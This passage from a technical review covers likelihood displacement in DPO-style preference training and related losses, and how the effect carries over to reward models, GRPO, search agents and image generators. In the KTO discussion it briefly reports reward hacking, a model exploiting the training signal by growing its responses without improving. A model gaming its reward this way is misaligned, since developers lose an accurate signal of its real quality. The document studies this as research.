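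The ratio of the winner's weight to the loser's is $|y_l|/|y_w|$. If the loser has 200 tokens and the winner 100, the winner gets twice the loser's weight. A winner longer than the loser gets the smaller weight, but its gradient sums over more tokens. Normalisation therefore helps mainly when one gradient dominates because the responses differ in length.

SimPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, so both averages can fall without raising the loss. Both did fall in the TL;DR runs. The SimPO paper nevertheless reports better win rates than DPO's, and the method saves the memory that a reference model would occupy, so a loss can evidently be useful without keeping the winner's probability up.

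*DPO-Shift* multiplies the loser's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_w - f\,\ell_l]\big)$$

The factor $f$ can stay fixed or change linearly during training, and the ratio of the weights is $1/f$. Compared with DPO, the first training step adds an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle a,b\rangle$ to the winner's change and an amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle a,b\rangle - \|b\|^2\big)$ to the margin's change. When the gradients align and the loser's gradient is large, the winner's change is therefore higher than under DPO and the margin's change is lower.

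On UltraFeedback test pairs, using a Llama-3-8B model after SFT, the paper found that a weaker push on the loser had a positive effect on the winner for 71.4% of pairs and a negative effect on the margin for 81.7%. It recommends keeping $f$ close to 1, so that the winner gains and the margin shrinks only slightly. With Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, it reports higher winner probabilities than DPO. It also reports better scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions scored by a GPT-4 judge, and a higher win rate in a test of its own.

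A less favourable outside test comes from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which compared several remedies on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The table gives the average changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Training | Winner | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| SFT on winners and losers, then DPO | −12.20 | +8.86 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
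| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely slowed the fall in the winner's probability here, and the margin grew slightly instead of shrinking, so the predicted trade-off didn't appear. The result may depend on the choice of $f$. The second row is for the longer SFT stage that Ren and Sutherland had used to counter squeezing. It reduced the fall in the probability of unrelated responses, but not in the winner's.

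The last two rows come from the paper's own method, which replaces the constant factor with a gate $g$ that depends on the loser's current probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_w - g\,\ell_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ summarises how probable the loser is, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$, normally 50, sets how sharply the gate closes. One version sets $s$ to the geometric mean of the loser's token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.10. A loser with a mean of 0.3 then keeps almost its full weight, while one with a mean of 0.05 keeps about 8%. The other version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, and never reduces the loser's weight below about 44%. The gate closely resembles the cooling weight that Zhang and colleagues applied to vision-language models in 2025.

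Gating reduces the loser's contribution to the gradient. It also makes the effective margin smaller, so the logistic weight shrinks more slowly and training keeps pushing the winner's probability up. When $g$ is close to zero, the loss is almost $-\log \sigma(\beta \ell_w)$, which depends only on the winner and falls as the winner's probability rises.

The winner's log-probability rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The improvement over DPO was largest on Pythia-410M with UltraFeedback, where the change in log-probability went from −7.33 to +11.82. On LLaMA-7B, DPO itself caused almost no drop, changing the winner's log-probability by −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other.

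There is little evidence on whether the gate improves a model's answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from models trained with gated and ungated versions of several losses, and the gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons. With 30 prompts, the uncertainty is about nine percentage points, so the lower results could be ties. The method's developers ran all the tests, and the models they trained date from 2023 and early 2024. The gate reuses probabilities that the loss already needs, but the best threshold varies with the model and dataset. In one variant with a longer SFT stage, the gate hardly closed on Pythia-410M, and the winner still fell by 5.42.

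*ACPO* (asymmetric constrained preference optimization) also scales the loser's term, but relaxes the push once a pair reaches a target margin. It was developed for vision-language models, whose winners and losers often share correct descriptions of the same image. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ as the implicit rewards, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat\alpha\,\hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\hat r_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\hat r_l},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

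The clamp keeps $\hat\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the target $\delta(|y_w| + |y_l|)$ is 2, a pair with a winner's reward of −1 and a loser's reward of −1.5 has a margin of 0.5, which is below the target, so $\hat\alpha$ stays at 1 and the pair keeps the full DPO push. A pair with rewards of 0.5 and −4 has a margin of 4.5, which is above the target, so $\hat\alpha$ drops to 0.375. If the winner's reward alone exceeds 2 and the loser's is negative, $\hat\alpha$ is 0 and the loss stops pushing the loser's probability down.

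Because the target grows with length, the method can differ from DPO on long responses only if $\delta$ is much smaller than 0.1, the value the paper uses to illustrate the idea. At $\delta = 0.1$, two responses of 100 tokens each have a target of 20. By the time a pair reached that margin, DPO's weight would be about two in a billion, so there would be almost no gradient left for the method to reduce.

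The tests used InternVL3-Instruct models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 320,000 private preference pairs. According to the paper, the winner's implicit reward stopped declining, and ACPO generally did better than DPO, IPO, SimPO and DPO-Shift on tests of hallucination and general visual understanding. Outsiders can't repeat the training without the private pairs. The paper also calls likelihood displacement a primary cause of hallucination in these models, but an improvement in both displacement and hallucination isn't enough to support that claim.

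### A separate target for each response

Pointwise losses give the winner and loser their own terms, so that a fall in one no longer compensates for a fall in the other. Yuan and colleagues write self-play preference optimization (SPPO), without its reference policy, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \big(\log \pi_w - \beta^{-1}\big)^2 + \big(\log \pi_l + \beta^{-1}\big)^2$$

The analysis of SPPO assumes that $\beta^{-1}$ is very large. The winner's target is then positive, and since no log-probability can exceed zero, the loss always pushes the winner's log-probability up. Each response's weight is proportional to its distance from its target. With $\beta^{-1}$ at 1,000 and both log-probabilities at −250, the winner is 1,250 from its target and the loser is 750 from its own, a ratio of 1.67. If both log-probabilities fall to −300, the ratio rises to 1.86. SPPO's loss therefore responds when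 both fall by the same amount, while DPO's does not. This is consistent with the TL;DR runs, where winners rose and losers fell under SPPO, though those runs don't show whether the summaries improved.

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) combines the two approaches by adding a term that pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target. In the comparison on Pythia-410M, this term raised the winner by 1.03 without any gating.

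Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs at all, only a label saying whether a response is desirable. For one desirable and one undesirable response, and leaving out constants, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - z)\big) - \lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - \ell_l)\big)$$

The reference point $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference policy overall. Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether the winner's probability rises, because the ratio of the weights depends on $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$, which developers choose for each task.

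Guo and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found that a pointwise loss can still fail. When they trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences at $\beta = 0.1$, the average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses dropped by 6.64%. They treat growing length as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the training signal without getting better. When they tuned $\beta$ for each method, KTO had a clearly higher win rate than DPO and produced shorter responses.

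### One stand-in for every other response

The losses so far still use only the labelled responses. PRO, the method of Guo and colleagues, follows from their diagnosis that DPO applies its regularizer too narrowly. It adds one artificial response $\mathcal{H}$ that stands for all unlabelled text. Its probability is easy to compute, because it is whatever the labelled responses leave over:

$$\pi(\mathcal{H}) = 1 - \sum_{y \notin \mathcal{H}} \pi(y)$$

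The general loss keeps the optimizer on labelled data and computes the regularizer over the labelled responses and $\mathcal{H}$, with the coefficient $\alpha$ setting its strength. For pairwise data Guo and colleagues derive a simpler special case. For a single pair, and up to a constant factor, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \kappa \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \Big[\log \sigma(\hat r_y - \hat r_{\mathcal{H}}) + \log \sigma(\hat r_{\mathcal{H}} - \hat r_y)\Big]$$

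The first term is the DPO loss. The other terms act like invented judgments in which each labelled response ties with the stand-in. The constant $\kappa$ equals $(1-\eta)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the share of the regularizer's weight that goes to labelled responses.

The formula simplifies further for real text because the two labelled responses have almost no probability. $\pi(\mathcal{H})$ is therefore practically 1 under both the policy and the reference policy, and the implicit reward of $\mathcal{H}$ is practically zero. The added terms then penalise any change in a labelled response's probability from its reference value, up or down. If training could set each log-probability freely, the loss with $\eta = 0.5$ would have a finite optimum, unlike DPO's, with an implicit reward of 0.53 for the winner and −0.53 for the loser. At $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's log-probability would rise by 5.3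 and the loser's would fall by 5.3.

PRO controls the total probability of the unlabelled responses, but not which of them gain probability. Guo and colleagues argue that this limitation is minor, because nearly all of those responses start out extremely improbable. They also prove that an optimum exists in the pairwise case whenever $\alpha$ is at least $1/\eta^2$.

In the reported experiments, PRO raised the winners' probability with pairwise, binary and scalar feedback. When Pythia-6.9B was trained with PRO, response length and win rate stayed steady, whereas under DPO length grew sharply and the win rate dropped.

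| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |
| PRO, binary labels | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 |

AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to a strong model's, adjusted here for length. ARC is a set of science questions. PRO's largest advantage is on IFEval, where it beats DPO by about 10 points. Each entry is the method's best result over several values of $\beta$, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

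The extra computation is negligible, but $\alpha$ can need careful tuning. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses from the dialogue data, PRO with its earlier $\alpha$ of 2.5 won only 5.57% of comparisons, and the model produced many repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% PRO had reached with all the data.

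### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which the DPO loss is derived. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between two policies by applying a function $f$ to the ratio $t$ of each response's new probability to its reference probability, then averaging under the reference policy. The KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. Other functions lead to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

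where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, or bowl-shaped. Pipano and colleagues show that this is unnecessary. For a smooth enough $f$, the derivation works exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ goes to zero. This guarantees that the best policy gives every response some probability.

Pipano and colleagues' second condition is that $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above to resist displacement. They prove that this is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The minimum is at 0.37 for the KL divergence and 0.57 for a method called χPO, so neither meets the condition.

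They choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is not convex but meets both conditions. Its slope is $(\log t)/t$, so the loss, called SquaredPO, becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\,\ell_w - \frac{\beta}{t_l}\,\ell_l\right)$$

This method is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and each $\beta$ grows as its response loses probability. Pipano and colleagues suggest that resistance to further decline therefore increases as the winner's probability falls.

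That explanation is incomplete, because the same factor also strengthens the push on the loser. If the winner's log-ratio is −1 and the loser's is −2, the loser's weight is about four times the winner's. By the gradient condition, this makes it harder for the winner to rise. Early saturation may matter more. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, DPO's logistic weight drops to 5% when the margin reaches about 300. Under SquaredPO, it drops to 5% once the loser's log-probability has fallen by a little over 4, if the winner's hasn't changed. Training on that pair then nearly stops before the winner can fall far. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

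When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR, SquaredPO still lowered the winner's probability, but by less than DPO did, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the winners that lost probability in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often each trained model's summaries beat those of the original model.

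| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoids the decline but improves very little on the model it started from. After one epoch, the usual amount of training, DPO is at least as good. The two are almost equal on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO) and MT-Bench (7.924 and 7.925). SquaredPO adds no hyperparameter, and Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for their own loss.

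### Noisy pairs, shared tokens and on-policy data

Filtering by CHES score removes risky pairs. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues keep them but don't compute a preference gradient on them. Their method, ComPO, treats a pair as noisy if the reference model gives its two responses similar log-probabilities, and applies a standard loss to the clean pairs.

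For noisy pairs, the method makes small random changes to the model's output layer. After each change, it checks whether the winner has become more probable and the loser less probable, and records only a yes or no. It combines many of these answers to estimate a direction for the update, discards the small entries, and takes a step in that direction. A change that widens the margin but lowers the probability of both responses counts as a failure, so the test uses the information about absolute probabilities that DPO leaves out.

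Finding a random change that raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's takes more tries when the two responses' gradients are more closely aligned. For a single pair, the share of random directions that do both is the angle between the gradients divided by 360 degrees. This is 25% for orthogonal gradients and only about 5% for gradients with a cosine of 0.95. Each try requires evaluating both responses again, but if the changes are restricted to the output layer, this takes less computation than rerunning the whole network.

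Chen and colleagues prove that the basic method converges if the objective is smooth, its gradient is concentrated in a few parameters, and the yes-or-no test agrees with the true objective. The last assumption is strong, because a change that helps one pair may not improve the model overall. They report higher length-adjusted win rates on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, which are newer than most models in this literature. They claim only that their measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement, which is suitably cautious. So far, only the group that developed the method has reported these results.

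Another way to keep similar pairs is to ignore the text that the two responses share. Yuan and colleagues propose learning a score for each token, including in the margin only tokens whose score is above a threshold, and penalising the number included. In the sentiment example, the loss would ideally compare "positive" with "negative" and skip the identical words after them. Like their normalised gradients, this is a proposed loss, and its benefit depends on whether the learned scores select the right tokens.

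On-policy pairs, which gave DPO better results in *3D-Properties*, don't reliably keep the winner's probability up. Under plain DPO, it fell in the GSM8K runs by Pang and colleagues and in the refusal experiment, even though the models had written their own responses. Sampling is also slow. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it.

Fresh samples can be useful even without new judgments. The online version of ComPO still takes its preferences from labelled pairs, but it also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. It uses this estimate, which reflects drift on text that the pairs don't cover, to control the step size.

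## Does the same happen in reward models, reinforcement learning and image generators?

DPO's loss comes from reward modelling, and developers have since applied it to image generators. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, but it also raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others through shared parameters. The preferred output's score or probability can fall in all three settings, but the consequences differ.

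### Raw scores in reward models

A reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so the one-step equations for log-probabilities also hold for scores. The winner's score can therefore fall while the gap grows if the gradients of the two scores point in similar enough directions and the loser's gradient is longer.

The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as the inner product of a trainable vector $v$ and the response's hidden embedding. If only $v$ is trainable, the gradient of each score is the embedding itself. If the embeddings are $(1,1)$ for the winner and $(2,1)$ for the loser, like the gradients in the earlier example, a step of size 1 lowers the winner's score by 1 and the loser's by 2. Such a step cannot lower the probability of a one-token winner in a language model where only the final matrix is trainable, because each token has its own row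 in that matrix, whereas all responses share $v$ in a reward model. This is a deduction from the formula, not a measured result. The usual test of a reward model, accuracy on pairs, would not reveal the drop in the winner's score.

The fall in score doesn't change the KL-penalised optimum if the scores of all responses to the prompt fall by the same amount, because dividing by the partition function cancels a common shift. But training on one pair doesn't guarantee a common shift. If the winner's and loser's scores both drop by 2 while a third response's score stays the same, then with $\beta = 1$ the odds that the optimal policy produces the third response rather than the winner rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

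Even a shift common to both responses matters when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and those to another score −3 and −5. A filter that keeps every response above zero would keep the first prompt's lower-scoring response and discard the second prompt's higher-scoring one, although the training pairs never compared the two prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant, so adding more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity.

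*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. Routing requests between models and blocking unsafe answers both need a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities. However, a layer whose only input is the score cannot undo shifts that differ between prompts.

Ensembles of reward models have a similar problem, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out. A cautious developer might give each response the lowest score that any model in the ensemble assigns it. If one model scores responses A and B at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 0 and 2, the lowest scores are 0 and 2, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lowest scores are now 5 and 4, so A wins. The paper's remedy is to penalise the sum of the two scores:

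$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

The added term pulls each pair's scores to opposite sides of zero, so they can no longer both drift down without increasing the loss. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same term in a 4-billion-parameter reward model for mathematical solutions, and reports that it separates good solutions from bad ones more clearly. But centring does not measure absolute quality, because the term pushes the better of two answers above zero even if both are terrible.

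### Sampling from the current policy

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and receives a reward for each. The update multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own samples. The subtraction makes the updates less noisy, and training then lowers the probability of responses with below-average rewards.

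Unlike the DPO loss, expected reward depends on absolute probabilities. Policies P, Q and R in the earlier example have the same DPO loss, but their expected rewards are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.03 if the winner earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Training on fresh samples can also correct some mistakes that don't show up in fixed pairs, because when probability moves to a bad response outside the original data, the model starts to write that response and training can then lower its probability.

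Sampling also limits the push on rare failures. If every response had its own logit, the expected change in a response's logit would be proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A failed response with probability 0.0001 therefore gets almost no push on average, whereas a DPO pair can push an equally rare loser down at nearly full strength.

Even with separate logits, a correct response can lose probability to another correct one. Suppose correct solutions A and B have probabilities 0.80 and 0.01, and a wrong solution has 0.19. One expected update with a step size of 1 raises A to 0.843 and lowers B to 0.009. B's fall is benign because the total probability of a correct answer still rises, from 0.81 to 0.85.

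### Failed samples in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train models on mathematics and code, takes its baseline from a group of samples. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a share $p$ of correct responses, the advantages are

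$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Because the weights always sum to zero, an equal fall in the log-probability of all eight responses doesn't change the objective for a single update, to first order. The DPO loss is likewise unchanged when both responses in a pair fall equally. Lowering the probability of a wrong response can also lower that of a correct one through shared parameters, particularly when the two contain many of the same steps.

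*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines lazy likelihood displacement as training that lowers a correct response's log-probability or raises it only slightly. This is broader than likelihood displacement, which requires the log-probability to fall.

They tested for it with two small Qwen models on the MATH dataset and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model wrote eight responses per question, and they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they reset the model to its starting parameters, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the correct responses' log-probability. They then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero, which removes the penalty on incorrect responses.

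Under GRPO, the correct responses to many questions gained little probability, and for the DeepSeek model a significant share lost probability. Without the negative push, the gains were much larger, and for many questions they were several times as large. Because the resets rule out interference between questions, this is good evidence that pushing down failed samples limits how much probability correct ones gain. Sampling from the current policy evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

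The smallest gains came from questions where a failed response was nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A failed response lists the primes correctly, then leaves 29 out of the final set and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of that response equally, including the correct steps.

Deng and colleagues extend the hidden-embedding analysis behind the CHES score to groups and derive a score for each question. For the DeepSeek model, the ten highest-scoring questions included five of the ten with the smallest gains. Ten questions chosen at random would include fewer than two of those.

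However, removing every negative push lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after full training, from 41.14 with GRPO to 39.84. The one-update test favours training on correct responses alone because it measures the same correct responses that the update trains on. In expectation over large groups, pushes on failed responses contribute a share $p$ of the useful gradient for each question, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are correct. When three-quarters of the responses are correct, dropping the failures discards three-quarters of that gradient.

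The proposed method instead reduces the penalty on tokens in failed responses that appear, from their embeddings, to lower the probability of correct ones. Its average score on the same benchmarks was 41.94. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 33.88 to 36.30, but scores fell on two of the five benchmarks, and the largest gain, on AMC, was only five problems. The effect on log-probabilities is clearer than the benefit to accuracy.

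### Collapse in search agents

The effect can be more serious when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. In the run they describe, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

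By step 140, the first query in about 60% of the failed responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising many good queries. The team also repeated the one-update test with the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and found that, between steps 120 and 140, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions tested.

Token entropy rose steeply before the collapse, whereas the squeezing effect would lower entropy by making predictions more peaked. The rise is hardly independent evidence of falling likelihood, because a model's entropy is the negative of the average log-probability of its own samples. The one-update test is more informative.

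All four models trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps. Deng and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty when a query or answer, taken as a whole, became less likely in a response with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens responsible for the drop. A weight of 0.2 kept training stable, while a weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average accuracy of 0.480 on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. That baseline comes from an earlier study with a slightly different limit on search rounds.

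The result supports the claim that displacement drives the collapse but does not prove it. A penalty on falling likelihoods also limits how far each update can move the policy, and that limit alone might stabilise training.

### Denoising error in place of log-probability

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Its developers define a process that turns data into noise and train the model to reverse it (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). In a common version, training adds known noise to an image and the network predicts that noise. The denoising error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise.

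A language model can compute the log-probability of a response directly, but a diffusion model has no practical way to do this for an image. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO, from 2024, substitutes the improvement in denoising error over the reference model. The substitution rests on a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which breaks down into weighted denoising errors at different noise levels. With $e$ for the trained model's error and $e^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the loss at one noise level is

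$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e_w - e_w^{\text{ref}}) - (e_l - e_l^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

If the winner's error rises by 2 and the loser's by 5, the winner's error minus the loser's falls by 3, so the loss improves even though the model has become worse at denoising both images. The winner's error can also fall only slightly, whereas the loser's can grow without limit. Even a perfect model makes some error, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one.

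In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. The model's denoising errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise while the gap between them widened as intended, and image quality could deteriorate. *Reg-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem in video generators.

To first order, the winner's error rises under the same gradient condition that makes a language model's winner less probable. Fu and colleagues therefore multiply the loser's gradient by a factor meant to keep the winner's error from rising. If the winner's gradient is $(1,1)$ and the loser's is $(2,1)$, this factor can be at most 2/3. Computing the exact limit would require gradients for all the parameters, so they estimate it from the network's outputs and add a safety margin. The guarantee that the winner's error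 won't rise applies only to the exact limit.

### Outputs that drift from realistic images

Flow models also turn noise into images, but the network predicts a velocity. On a straight path between an image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, the correct velocity is $x_1 - x_0$. FlowDPO uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with the squared velocity error as $e$.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that FlowDPO can push outputs away from realistic images. Realistic images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The ideal KL-penalised policy only reweights what the reference model can already produce, so it stays on the reference model's manifold. FlowDPO, however, changes the paths that lead from noise to images, and subtracting the loser's error can push the end of a path off the manifold. They prove that a small enough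 training step pushes the end point off the manifold whenever it moves that point partly at right angles to the manifold. The theorem applies to any loss, and does not show that every FlowDPO step pushes outputs off the manifold.

A test of the idea used a curved surface in three dimensions, with two raised areas as the preferred region and a central dip as the dispreferred one. Each method trained the same small flow model for 10,000 steps and then generated 10,000 points. A point counted as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

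| Training | In preferred region | On surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| Diffusion-SDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 66.1% | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$, with winner fine-tuning | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
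| ThermoDPO-weighted, $\beta = 1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

At $\beta = 1$, FlowDPO scored well on preference, but none of its outputs were valid. Raising $\beta$ kept most points on the surface but lost much of the preference gain. Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO, which adds a penalty on the winner's own velocity error. Fine-tuning on winners did almost as well, so keeping the winner's error low probably accounts for much of the benefit.

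They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for how accurately the images rendered text. GenEval measures whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv3 predicts human preference.

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
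| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO improved the trained skill but worsened the other two measures. These scores fit the drift account, but they don't show whether the winner's velocity error rose or how far the outputs moved from realistic images, a distance that can be measured exactly only in toy problems. Another toy study, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), found that DPO, KTO and InPO also drifted off a manifold made of two semicircles. Both studies propose replacements for the losses they criticise.

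### Which parts of the mechanism carry over

| Setting | Objective that depends only on differences | Shared parameters | Softmax over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Yes | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Only within one update, to first order | Yes | Yes, over tokens |
| Diffusion and flow DPO | Yes, in errors | Yes | No |

Shared parameters are the only part of the explanation that applies to all three settings. The squeezing effect requires a softmax, so it can contribute to displacement in GRPO but cannot explain a falling score in a reward model or a rising denoising error in an image generator.

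## What can be concluded about a policy from its preference-training results?

A DPO run usually produces curves for the loss, the margin, the share of pairs the model orders correctly, and the implicit rewards of winners and losers. A developer might conclude from them that the policy ranks response A above response B, that it produces A more often than before, or that it produces good responses more often. These claims are independent. If training raises the probability of A from 10% to 30% and lowers that of B from 90% to 70%, the policy produces A three times as often but still ranks B higher. A policy can also produce good responses more often while producing A less often, if other good responses replace A.

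### A winner that falls by 20

Suppose training lowers the winner's log-probability by 20 and the loser's by 60, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Measurement | Value for this pair | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 40 | The odds of the winner over the loser have grown by a factor of $e^{40}$ |
| Loss | 0.018, down from 0.693 | The same growth, on another scale |
| Implied preference | 98% | The implicit rewards predict that a judge would pick the winner 98% of the time |
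| Preference accuracy | Correct | The margin is above zero |
| Winner's implicit reward | −2 | This exact text is about two billionths as likely as before |
| Loser's implicit reward | −6 | This exact text is about $10^{26}$ times less likely than before |

The first four rows depend only on the difference of 40, so they would be identical if the winner had risen by 50 and the loser by 10. The 98% is easy to misread, because it is a prediction about a judge's choice between two given texts and not the chance that the model writes the winner. (Training software often logs the margin already multiplied by $\beta$, so the curve would show 4.)

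The two implicit rewards do distinguish these cases, so they are the most informative of the usual curves. But each curve is an average over many pairs. An average change of −20 could mean that every winner fell by 20, or that half fell by 50 and half rose by 10. *DPO-Shift* therefore plots the whole distribution of log-probabilities on UltraFeedback test pairs. After DPO, far fewer responses had a very high likelihood, and more fell in some other parts of the distribution.

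Accuracy also depends on what the labels mean. In one UltraFeedback pair that *DPO-Shift* reproduces, the winner and the loser are both "Female." No policy can give two identical texts different probabilities, so the margin is always zero. In another pair, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to "Dan got coke out of the cooler." Both answers give the same information, so a policy that orders this pair correctly may have learned something about phrasing.

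### One text and a kind of text

A fall to two billionths of the original probability is less drastic than it sounds for a 200-token response, because it averages a factor of only 0.905 per token. And if the preferred response's log-probability started at −250, the model would practically never have written that exact text, before or after training.

Users notice the total probability of a kind of response. For the set $R$ of all refusals, this is

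$$\pi(R \mid x) = \sum_{y \in R} \pi(y \mid x)$$

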